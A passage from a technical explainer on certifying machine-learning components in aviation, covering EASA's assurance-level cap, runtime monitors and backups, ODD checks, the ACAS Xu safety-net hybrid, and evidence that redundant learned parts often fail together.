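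*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two ideas in the proposed Issue 3 that could ease the restriction. One is the one-level reduction for a function that makes operations safer overall. This would matter most for a level B function, because it would bring the function down to C, the highest level EASA accepts now, but the blog post does not explain whether applicants could use the reduction this way. The other is "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights to collect data on its performance. If nobody relied on its output, a manufacturer could gather experience with a landing network on airliners before seeking approval to use it. The post also mentions strict limits on criticality for ready-made models such as large language models.

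EASA still has to write the rules that will apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation. It planned to publish a second proposal for this purpose in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The proposal had not appeared by 10 September, when EASA's rulemaking manager for AI was due to give an update on the work at a conference in Cologne.

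## Monitors and backup channels around a learned component

Under EASA's level C cap, a learned component of a hazardous or catastrophic function relies on the equipment around it to handle its errors. That equipment changes how an error affects the aircraft but does not make the network more accurate.

### Turning an undetected error into an announced loss

When the landing system's monitor catches an estimator error in time, it changes the failure condition from misleading guidance (catastrophic) to an announced loss of guidance (major). The crew then go around instead of following the misleading guidance into the ground.

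As an invented example, suppose that the estimator gives misleading guidance on 1 approach in 10,000. The monitor catches 99% of these errors in time (its detection coverage) and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 of the approaches where the estimator is right. A million approaches would then turn out as follows:

| Estimator | Monitor | Result | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Catches the error | Announced loss | 99 |
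| Wrong | Misses the error | Misleading guidance | 1 |
| Right | False alarm | Announced loss | About 1,000 |
| Right | No alarm | Normal guidance | About 998,900 |

The monitor cuts cases of misleading guidance from 100 to 1. It also causes about 1,100 announced losses of guidance, and in about 1,000 of them the guidance was correct.

Neither result is good enough if network errors and false alarms count towards the numerical targets, a question covered in "Assurance levels and measured error rates". If each approach ends a two-hour flight, one missed error in a million approaches is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, 500 times the target for a catastrophic condition. The announced losses come to about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, 55 times the target for a major condition. Even without false alarms, the 99 caught errors would be about five times the major target.

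So a monitor cannot rescue an arbitrarily bad estimator. At best, the estimator may be wrong 10⁻⁵ times per hour and the monitor may miss one error in 10,000, because 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹. False alarms use up part of the same 10⁻⁵. (Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail on the approaches where the estimator does, which "Whether the errors of redundant parts are independent" examines.)

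Switching off a faulty network helps only where losing its function is less dangerous than performing it wrongly. A crew that loses landing guidance, for example, can climb away. But if a network keeps an unstable aircraft upright, switching it off is as bad as letting it steer wrongly, so the aircraft needs a backup that can take over.

### A conventional check on the output

The landing monitor is the simplest of four common arrangements. The monitor has assurance level A, and the estimator can have level C, provided EASA accepts that a monitor outside the ML constituent can lower the constituent's level.

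The monitor has to detect a position error while the crew can still recover. Its designers control this mainly through the threshold, which is how far the two position sources must disagree to trigger the alarm. A low threshold catches errors early, but ordinary noise in the sources will sometimes cause a false alarm.

Suppose the sideways difference between the two sources is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 metres when both work properly. The monitor makes 60 independent comparisons in the last minute of the approach. When the estimator goes wrong, its error grows by 2 metres per second while the aircraft descends 12 feet per second.

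| Threshold | Approaches with a false alarm | Time for the error to reach the threshold | Height lost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 metres | About 1 in 7 | 3 seconds | 36 feet |
| 8 metres | About 1 in 260 | 4 seconds | 48 feet |
| 10 metres | About 1 in 29,000 | 5 seconds | 60 feet |

The false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 assumed earlier would need a threshold of about 8.6 metres.

Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for two alarms in a row. With the 6-metre threshold, this brings false alarms down to about 1 approach in 2,300 and adds one second. The delay is then the same as with a single alarm at 8 metres, but false alarms are much rarer. The gain depends on successive comparisons being independent, but satellite navigation errors often drift over minutes, so if drift puts one comparison 6 metres off, the next probably will be too. Real errors also tend to include more extreme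 values than a normal distribution predicts, so the false-alarm figures in the table are probably optimistic, especially for the higher thresholds.

False alarms are also likely to cluster in haze, which makes the estimator noisier. The guidance would then disappear most often on the approaches where pilots most need it.

### A switch to a simpler backup

In the next arrangement, the monitor hands control to a simpler conventional function instead of only removing the output. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" of the late 1990s, in which a dependable controller protects a high-performance one. Aviation engineers call it run-time assurance because the protection comes from how the system operates rather than from how the protected part was developed.

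ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes an architecture for monitoring a function and switching to a backup. The "complex function" is any function that lacks conventional assurance, such as a neural network. An input manager checks incoming data before the other protective parts use them. A safety monitor tracks the complex function, the behaviour of the aircraft, or both. If either goes beyond a trigger threshold, the monitor signals a switch to use the output of a recovery function instead. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active.

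The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all have the same assurance level as the function they protect. In an example from Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, a function that requires FDAL A needs all three parts at FDAL A. That makes the backup more expensive than a simple output check, because the manufacturer has to build a second way of controlling the aircraft and develop it to the highest level.

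The monitor can check only the state of the aircraft, without judging whether the network is right, and switch to the recovery function while that function can still keep the aircraft safe. Suppose the recovery function in the landing system is a conventional program that makes the aircraft climb away. Detection and switching take 1.5 seconds, during which the aircraft, descending at 12 feet per second, loses 18 feet. If the program then slows the descent by 3 feet per second every second, the aircraft loses another 12² ÷ (2 × 3) = 24 feet before it stops descending. A switch below 42 feet therefore comes too late to keep the wheels off the ground. Touching down during a go-around is survivable on the runway but may not be on the grass beside it.

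F3269 requires every operating point to have both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour there and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or prohibit operation at that point. For the landing system, the manufacturer could require the crew to take over visually above 42 feet, or add a second recovery function that holds the last verified path for the remaining 3.5 seconds.

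A false alarm disrupts the flight less if the backup can continue the task. A recovery function that steers by satellite navigation could take over without passengers noticing, while one that only climbs away would turn each false alarm into a go-around. The monitor may also return control to the network once the network behaves acceptably again. Designers then have to prevent "chattering", in which the switch flips back and forth because the network is close to the threshold. A common remedy is to return control only when the disagreement has fallen well below the level that triggered the switch.

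ASTM F3269 presents run-time assurance as an alternative to conventional development assurance, so the complex function may have no development assurance. ARP4754 is stricter because it requires at least level C for every member of a catastrophic failure set. ASTM wrote F3269 with uncrewed aircraft in mind, although it says the practice may suit some crewed ones. An airliner manufacturer could copy the architecture, but could not use it to justify a network developed without any assurance level.

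The practice makes learned parts easier to upgrade after certification. The protective parts do not rely on how the complex function works inside, so upgrading that function requires fewer changes to the approval. For example, a developer could retrain the network on new images without redoing the whole safety case.

### A check that inputs lie within the ODD

A monitor can also examine the network's inputs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, calls this an essential prerequisite for performance guarantees.

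EASA sets out three measures in MOC-SA-01-3, one of the nine anticipated means of compliance for its safety assessment objective:

- monitoring that detects inputs outside the constituent's operational design domain (ODD) or the larger system's operational domain;
- functions that let the constituent continue to deliver the intended behaviour when inputs leave the ODD;
- functions that keep the system safe when inputs leave the operational domain.

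For the landing system, a snow-covered runway might be outside the ODD but inside the operational domain, and conventional software could steer by satellite navigation instead. Volcanic ash might be outside both, and EASA accepts that the system cannot fulfil its function in that case but expects an alert and a procedure for the crew.

Part of this monitoring is easy. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), list altitude, lighting, rain, snow, fog and geographical boundaries among the conditions a system can supervise in flight. A conventional program can compare each with a limit, often long before the aircraft relies on the network. For instance, it can check the reported weather ten minutes before landing, whereas a splash of mud on the lens needs a much faster response.

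These limits can be crude. Torens and Gupta give operation between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. as an example of a constraint, and a system that enforced it would disable the function at 2.05 p.m. even in perfect light. The input is outside the ODD, so this is technically not a false alarm, but the crew still loses the function. Separate limits can also let through combinations the developers never covered. If the training images include snow only at noon and dusk only with dry runways, snow at dusk still passes both checks.

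An ODD monitor also cannot justify a lower assurance level for the network by itself, because the network can make errors on images inside the ODD. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors in a million approaches come from inputs outside the ODD, and the monitor catches 99% of them. About one of those 80 gets through, along with all 20 errors inside the ODD. For those 20, the network is the only member of its failure set and needs level A. It could have a lower level only if an output check or a backup had the high one.

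### A limit on the learned part's authority

Designers can limit the damage from an error instead of trying to detect it. In this version of the landing system, conventional software steers by satellite navigation, and the network can shift the path sideways by at most 5 metres. If the satellite position is never more than 8 metres off, the aircraft stays within 13 metres of the centreline, and a wheel leaves the runway only at 18.5 metres.

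The limiter needs no detection, takes no time to react and raises no false alarms. It also works if both sources are wrong in the same direction, because the 13 metres already allow for the worst case for each. A shared error is the main danger for the other arrangements.

However, the limiter restricts good corrections as well as bad ones. If the satellite position is 8 metres off and the network has measured this error exactly, the aircraft still receives only 5 metres of the correction and lands 3 metres to the side.

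The limiter and the conventional guidance both need level A, because an error in either could put the aircraft beside the runway. The network needs at least level C, because if the limiter failed, an erroneous network output would have full authority. The safety team also has to check what a sudden 5-metre shift does just before touchdown, and might limit the rate of change to, for example, half a metre per second.

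Limits can apply to sequences of advice as well as to distances. ACAS X, a family of systems that advise aircraft how to avoid each other, excludes some sequences, such as telling the pilot to climb right after ordering a strong descent. A network that scores the possible manoeuvres cannot select an excluded one, even if it gives that manoeuvre the highest score.

### The ACAS Xu hybrid

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, is the best-documented aviation example of a network with a conventional safety net. Its logic is a large table. For each combination of variables such as distance, angles and speeds, the table holds a score for each of five options: no manoeuvre, or a weak or strong turn left or right. The system advises the option with the best score.

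The table is too big for many aircraft computers. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), it takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while 45 small networks that approximate it need about 3 megabytes. But the networks do not match the table everywhere, and nobody had proved that aircraft following them would never collide.

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) tried to compress the ACAS-Xu table with a neural network without losing safety. They divided the possible inputs into boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. Where they could not confirm this, they stored the table's own entries in a "safety net". In flight, a check module uses the safety net's advice if it contains the current situation, and the network's advice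 otherwise. Their two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases, and the safety nets took only 162 and 39 kilobytes. These results cover only part of the problem, with fixed speeds and no time left until closest approach.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026) built open-source versions for simplified horizontal and vertical systems. They ran every point in each table through the networks and stored every mistake.

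| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points in the tables | About 2.2 million | About 36 million |
| Networks agree with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(The numbers of exceptions follow from the two rows above them.) Both would fit in a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. On a workstation, an answer took less than 0.1 milliseconds, and the system needs only one answer per second.

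At the points in the table, this safety net detects every error and raises no false alarms, because the developers find every mistake before the aircraft flies. The function is never lost, since the safety net supplies the right answer. A worse network only makes the list of exceptions longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this automatically meets EASA's objective on generalisation bounds, because there are no new inputs to generalise to. They trained and tested on the same data, which would not be acceptable for a runway detector.

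The guarantee covers only the points in the table. Real situations fall between them, so the system rounds each one to the nearest point. The horizontal system has 41 values for each angle, about 9 degrees apart on average, so rounding can change an angle by several degrees. The original table logic interpolates between points, and Damour and colleagues verified whole boxes rather than points. The sizes will also not apply to a production system, because at a similar spacing the full ACAS Xu problem has roughly 1.2 billion points for each part of the table that now has 53,792.

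Unlike a monitored landing system, the hybrid has no in-flight check on the network's answer when the current situation is not on the list of exceptions, and this affects its assurance level. If the flight computer rounded numbers differently from the workstation and this changed a close decision, nothing would catch the wrong advice. The network and the safety net are therefore not two independent members of a failure set, and ARP4754's options for dividing a level do not obviously apply. The case for the hybrid depends on exhaustive verification, which has to hold for the program as installed. Even evidence this strong would not exempt the network from EASA's cap.

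Another approach is to prove that the aircraft do not collide, without requiring the networks to match the table. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, bounded the networks' outputs and then worked out every way an encounter could develop. They proved horizontal and vertical networks safe for aircraft that manoeuvre within assumed limits. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters, which they could remove by penalising some of the advice during operation.

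### Whether a good monitor makes the network unnecessary

A conventional monitor that can tell right answers from wrong ones may make the network unnecessary, since the manufacturer could build the function from the monitor's technology instead. This is a serious objection to using a network in the landing system. A satellite receiver accurate enough to reveal an 8-metre error can nearly guide the aircraft by itself, and in the version with limited authority it does. The camera is worth including only if it provides finer accuracy, perhaps mainly in height, where satellite navigation is generally weaker. If jamming blocks the satellite signal, the monitor stops working, and the system has to withhold the camera's guidance too.

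Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose a learned planner chooses the order in which a drone visits ten places. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, but a conventional program can check a proposed one by testing about ten legs against a map of terrain and forbidden airspace. The program can reject a dangerous route without being able to find a good one. It won't detect that a route is needlessly long, but that is usually not a safety problem as long as the program also checks the fuel.

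EASA applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools that approved organisations use on the ground. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

ACAS Xu is different because the conventional table already has all the right answers, and the network only saves memory. The objection would be correct on a computer with enough memory to hold the table.

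The reply fails for much of computer vision. For example, if a network that looks for people on a runway reports a person at a certain spot, a conventional program could point a laser rangefinder there and test for an obstacle. But the dangerous error is missing a person, and when the network reports an empty runway, the program has no particular spot to test. It would have to search the whole runway itself, which is the original problem.

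Without a second source of information, a conventional program can still check whether the network's answers are consistent with each other and with physics. For example, it can flag a runway position that jumps 50 metres between two images. This check catches erratic errors but can miss consistent ones, such as mistaking a taxiway for the runway throughout the approach. Without a second source, the designer's remaining options are to limit the network's authority, restrict the operation, or accept a function whose failure is less severe.

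### When the monitor is learned too

Developers may also train a second model as the monitor. This option is most attractive for ODD checks on images, because nobody can specify limits for millions of pixels. EASA considers boundary checks relatively simple for inputs with few dimensions and much more complicated for images or language. For images and language, it suggests techniques such as an out-of-distribution discriminator, which estimates whether an input resembles the data used in development.

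A learned discriminator has the same weaknesses as the network it monitors, and it needs its own training data, ODD and evidence that it generalises. Under Issue 2 it cannot be assigned a level higher than C, so it cannot be the level A component that must be paired with a level C network for a catastrophic failure condition.

A discriminator's detection coverage is also hard to measure. The developers can test it on images of snow, smoke and cracked lenses, but they worry most about inputs nobody thought to collect. A discriminator that detects 99% of the unusual images in a test set may do far worse on a kind of image missing from the set.

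False alarms also add up quickly. If the discriminator examines ten images per second and wrongly rejects 1 normal image in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one image on about 6% of one-minute approaches. The designers would have to make the system wait for several rejections in a row before responding, which delays the response to a real problem.

Even a perfect discriminator would detect only whether an image is unusual, while the crew need to know whether the learned component has interpreted it correctly. An unusual image can still be easy to interpret, and the component can misread a typical one, such as an image of a taxiway in clear sunlight, which may look very much like the training images.

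The problem may grow as people move further from the controls. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's proposed Issue 3 includes an independent "operational oversight system" that would emulate a watchful human in some Level 3 operations. Conventional software suits parts of that job, such as enforcing altitude limits, but probably not noticing that a scene looks wrong. A developer who trains a model for that task may well use the same images that trained the model it monitors.

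## Whether the errors of redundant parts are independent

A monitor that misses one estimator error in 10,000 is good protection only if it does as well on the approaches where the estimator goes wrong. Every lowered assurance level depends on a similar assumption of independence, because ARP4754 lets engineers divide a level only between independent members. Most of the experimental evidence on pairs of learned parts contradicts that assumption.

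### What correlation does to the joint error probability

Suppose two parts each have a probability *p* of being wrong on a given approach. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability *p*². Otherwise the answer also depends on the correlation *r* between their errors, which is 0 for independent parts and 1 for parts that are always wrong together:

P(both wrong) = *p*² + *r p*(1 − *p*)

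The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Let X be 1 when the first part is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define Y the same way for the second part. The covariance of X and Y is P(both wrong) − *p*², and each has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation is the covariance divided by that variance, and rearranging this gives the formula.

If two parts are each wrong with probability *p* = 10⁻³ and their errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.1, the probability that both are wrong is 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ × 0.999, or about 10⁻⁴. That is a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ expected under independence. When one part is wrong, the other is also wrong about 10% of the time instead of 0.1%, even though a correlation of 0.1 would be considered weak in many fields.

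When *p* is much smaller than *r*, the joint probability is roughly *r* × *p*. The second part then cuts the error rate by a factor of about 1/*r*, which is ten in this case, however good the two parts are. The joint probability stays within twice what it would be for independent errors only if *r* is no larger than about *p*.

If the parts have different error probabilities, *p*₁*p*₂ replaces *p*², and √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) replaces *p*(1 − *p*). The best case given earlier for the estimator and its monitor was 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹. A correlation of 0.01 would raise it to about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

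Correlations of this size can arise even if the developers have no contact and use different images. Suppose 1% of approaches take place in haze, and two networks are each wrong on 10% of those approaches and never wrong otherwise. Each is then wrong on 1 approach in 1,000 overall. If their errors within haze are independent, both are wrong on 1% of hazy approaches, or 1 approach in 10,000 overall, and the formula gives *r* ≈ 0.1. The failures are correlated because haze makes the task harder for both networks at once.

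ARP4754's two kinds of independence concern how engineers specify and develop the parts. Multiplying the parts' failure probabilities is valid only if the parts fail independently, which no development procedure can guarantee.

### How two parts come to share an error

The table compares two possible partners for the landing system's network: a second network that also locates the runway in camera images, and the conventional monitor that uses satellite navigation. The examples are hypothetical.

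| Shared cause | Two networks | Network and conventional monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Neither set of images includes snow | Engineers set the monitor's threshold using the same recorded approaches |
| Labels | Both sets of labels mark the runway lights instead of the edge of the pavement | None, because the monitor uses no labels |
| Sensor | Mud covers the lens that both rely on | The network uses the satellite position to decide where in the image to look |
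| Specification | Both teams receive the wrong runway width | Both parts use an airport database that lists an old runway position |
| Hard scenes | Low sun hides the markings from any camera | A steep valley shades the runway and blocks satellite signals |

Engineers can design the system to avoid much of what the right-hand column lists, for example by keeping the satellite position out of the estimator. Making the two networks independent is harder. Delseny and colleagues point out that dissimilar learned parts require several different solutions to the same problem, and they consider it a challenge even to estimate how far such parts avoid common faults.

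### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The classic test of whether independently developed parts fail independently used conventional software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

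Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They accepted a program once it had passed 200 random tests, and used a different set of tests for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference version.

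Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs.

Some pairs were far worse than that average. One program failed 323 times, and a program from the other university failed on every one of those inputs. The second program failed 936 times in all, so if the failures had been independent, the two would have failed together on about 0.3 inputs (323 × 936 ÷ 1,000,000). The correlation between their failures works out at about 0.59.

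Redundancy still helped considerably. From the published counts, the average program failed on about 700 inputs and the average pair failed together on about 13. A pair was therefore some 50 times less likely to fail than a single program, but if failures had been independent, it would have been nearly 2,000 times less likely.

Capable programmers can make the same mistakes even when they work separately. In Knight and Leveson's study, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because the computer rounds the values. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for these errors.

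Knight and Leveson acknowledge the experiment's limits. Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and the result may not extend to other applications. They do not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

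Language models can now write many versions of a program with little effort, which has renewed interest in whether such versions fail independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five programming languages. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When one model had written all the versions, the vote achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. A manufacturer that used language models to write both a conventional monitor and its backup would have to consider that the two might fail together, even though neither would be a machine-learning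 component.

### Separately trained networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers on small public data sets, such as handwritten characters. Even when the networks had different architectures and were trained separately on separate data, their errors had a correlation close to 0.60. At *p* = 10⁻³, the formula then gives a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁴ that both networks err, so the second would prevent only 40% of the first one's errors. These are toy problems, so the exact figure can't be assumed to hold for runway detection.

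They also tried training groups of networks with an objective that penalised shared errors. This could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, studied a task closer to the landing example, finding objects in camera images from a driving simulator. For each pair of detectors, they measured how often both were wrong about an object and how often at least one was. The last column below shows the result of applying the correlation formula to their measurements. These values are approximate because the calculation assumes that the two detectors in a pair are equally accurate.

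| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n (same family) | 14.5% | 23.2% | About 0.7 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 27.5% | About 0.4 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | About 0.2 |

Choosing different designs clearly helps, more than the toy experiments might suggest, but it also makes the detectors disagree more often. Exactly one detector was wrong on about 9% of objects for the first pair and 25% for the last. A landing system that withholds guidance whenever its two networks disagree would therefore lose guidance much more often with the more diverse pair. If much better networks, with *p* = 10⁻³, still had a correlation of 0.2, they would err together 200 times as often as independent ones.

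Different designs help least where the input itself is ambiguous. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier, ranging from decision trees to recent neural networks, to identify land cover in an aerial image that records about 200 wavelengths of light. In one round of training, all ten misclassified 1,779 of the 39,191 test pixels, and all ten misclassified 1,156 of these in all five rounds. If each method had independently misclassified 40% of the pixels, all ten would have been wrong on the same pixel only about four times.

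In most of these shared errors, the methods mistook one particular class for one other. Faghih and colleagues attribute this to the light the two classes reflect, which would mean that no classifier could reliably separate them using that sensor's data. They may be right, but all ten methods also learned from the same part of the image, so a gap in the training data could have contributed. An applicant would need to know the cause, because more training images could correct only the errors that came from such a gap.

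Results for language models suggest that errors become more correlated as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had built them. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 shared 282 errors on 4,264 items, when about 45 would be expected if their errors were independent. Two runway detectors can be trained with far less shared data than language models have, so these results indicate a risk for detectors more than they predict what will happen.

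Kim and colleagues' measure is also useful because a comparison between two networks still raises the alarm when both are wrong but place the runway in different positions. The aircraft receives misleading guidance only if the two wrong positions match to within the threshold. The joint error probability therefore overstates the danger for a system that compares its channels, by an amount that depends on how often the errors match.

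### EASA's check for uncorrelated errors

MOC-SA-01-9, the verification item among EASA's nine anticipated means of compliance, covers redundancy. If an applicant duplicates a function in independent items to improve reliability, EASA asks for "particular care" to ensure that reliability does improve, for example by checking that items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors. For items without machine learning, EASA refers applicants to the traditional methods.

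An applicant could in principle use other evidence, but would need a good reason to leave out the check EASA names. EASA does not say how small a correlation counts as "uncorrelated", how much data the check needs, or how to treat a mixed pair, such as the learned estimator and its conventional monitor.

Manufacturers can test whether two networks' errors are independent because networks make errors fairly often. Suppose a manufacturer tests two networks on 100,000 approaches, and each is wrong on 100 of them. If their errors were independent, the networks would share 100 × 100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 errors on average. With a correlation of 0.1, they would share about ten, so a correlation that large is easy to detect.

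Ruling out a small correlation takes much more data. Gottschalk and colleagues derive the usual rule that testers need about 3/*q* independent trials in which an event never occurs to show with 95% confidence that its probability is below *q*. The table applies this rule to two parts with *p* = 10⁻³.

| Correlation to rule out | Joint error probability | Test approaches needed, with no shared error |
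|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | About 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | About 270,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | About 1.5 million |

Thousands of images from one approach do not count as thousands of trials, because they show the same runway in the same weather.

With these numbers, redundancy reduces the testing needed by much less than it was supposed to. A manufacturer that could assume independence could demonstrate a joint probability of 10⁻⁶ by testing each part on about 3,700 approaches without an error. Without that assumption, the same demonstration takes 3 million approaches, and demonstrating 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take 3 billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded for conventional software that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such low failure rates, and that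 the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

The mix of conditions in a test set matters as much as its size. In the haze example, a test set without haze contains no errors to correlate, and one with only hazy images shows no correlation because the two networks err independently within haze. The correlation of 0.1 appears only when the test set contains hazy and clear approaches in realistic proportions. An applicant could therefore run the check in good faith and find no correlation, even though the pair fails together a hundred times as often as independence would predict. Reporting each network's error rate by condition would reveal the problem, because both rates would rise sharply in haze.

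For these reasons, the check works best for rejecting claims of independence, since a high correlation is enough to do so. A low correlation supports such a claim only alongside an analysis of what the parts have in common, which conventional systems also need.

### Different data, different sensors and conventional channels

Separate training data is the obvious remedy for correlated errors, but probably the weakest on its own. Gottschalk and colleagues used it along with other measures and still found a correlation close to 0.60. Separate images can prevent two networks from learning the same mislabelled runway, but they don't prevent both from failing in low sun. Two data teams may also leave out the same rare conditions because images of them are hard to get.

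Gottschalk and colleagues simulated different sensors by giving networks different two-dimensional views of the same three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more efficiently than the other measures they tried, but the group still performed well short of independent networks. In practice, the benefit of a second sensor depends on whether it responds to different physical conditions. Visible-light and infrared cameras have different weaknesses at night, but thick fog can make both ineffective.

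Adding cameras of the same type is a weaker version of this remedy. Nagao and Machida gave one detector the images from five cameras mounted within 60 centimetres of the centre line. The share of objects on which every version was wrong fell from 19% with one camera to 10% with five, and to 4% with five different detectors on a single camera. The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of extra cameras, because the experiment scored all of them on the objects visible from the centre camera.

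*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a monitor that uses a separate sensing channel to detect conditions known to degrade a learned part, such as poor light. It also cites an objection from work on "model-centred assurance", whose proponents expect the main system to have better sensors than its monitor and would rather have the monitor use the same inputs. A cheap separate sensor may indeed raise many false alarms. But if the monitor and the main system share a lens and it gets muddy, the monitor cannot be the independent member of a failure set for the resulting errors. The objection is therefore a reason to buy a better second sensor.

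A pilot looking out of the window is also a second channel, and learned to see in a very different way from any network. *LAION-C* (2025) compares the errors of people and vision models on unusual images, using a measure that equals *r* when both are equally accurate, and reports values between 0.15 and 0.45. People and networks make different mistakes, but to some extent they find the same images hard, probably including images of a runway in haze.

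Pairing the network with a conventional channel that uses a different kind of sensor removes the largest number of shared causes of error. The satellite-navigation monitor uses no training images or labels and does not depend on light. The case for this pair is based on engineers' knowledge of how each part works, because none of these experiments measured the correlation between the errors of a vision network and those of a satellite receiver. The manufacturer would still have to look for the remaining links, such as the shared airport database, and protect against them separately.

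Restricting the operation can work as well as changing the equipment. If the landing system in the constructed example were unavailable in haze, its two networks would never be wrong together, but the system could not be used on 1% of approaches.

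## Assurance levels and measured error rates

Conventional safety analysis assigns failure rates to hardware components, but it assigns software an assurance level and no failure rate. A trained network also has an assurance level, but its developers can measure its error rate too. Regulators and standards bodies have not agreed on how to use that error rate.

### How a fixed network can have a probability of failure

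A frozen network gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so nothing in it is random. The chance comes from the images. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a model's failure probability by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(*x*), summed over every input *x* for which the model's answer is wrong

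If the landing network misreads one in a thousand of the images it receives in service, its failure probability is 10⁻³ per image. This probability depends on the mix of images as much as on the network, so it will be higher for an airline that uses the same network at hazier airports.

The definition also fits conventional software, because a coding error causes failures with some frequency. Engineers have rarely needed to know that frequency, because they correct the dangerous errors they find. But the developers of a vision network know that it gets some test images wrong, and they often cannot correct those errors without worsening its results on other images.

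This matters when the safety team draws a fault tree. Pai explains that fault trees usually leave out errors in conventional software, which has the same effect as giving them a probability of zero. Zero is hard to justify for a network whose developers have seen it fail once in a thousand images. Pai therefore includes the learned part's insufficient performance in the tree as an event with a probability, and acknowledges that this departs from convention.

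There are good reasons for the convention, though. A network's errors are still development errors, and duplicating the network does not remove them. Also, once a measured error rate is in the fault tree, someone will be tempted to multiply it by other numbers as if it were the failure rate of a hardware part such as a valve.

### What EASA, the standards group and the FAA want

Under MOC-SA-01-2 in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, the applicant chooses metrics that give information about the constituent's actual reliability. Where the safety assessment has to be quantitative, MOC-SA-01-7 adds that these metrics should provide a conservative estimate of the probability of each of the constituent's failure modes. EASA points out that failure rates for ordinary components are also often imprecise, and that applicants already have to allow for this without compromising safety. It concedes in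 a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more investigation. In its paper for the 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA still wants a clear link between the evidence about an AI-based system and the safety assessment.

In its August 2025 presentation, the joint SAE International and EUROCAE standards group treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and ties safety to performance thresholds. It also allows a qualified model to have "Open Problem Reports", which are records of known defects that remain at approval. The group treats the hardware that runs the model as ordinary hardware that can fail at random and therefore has a failure rate.

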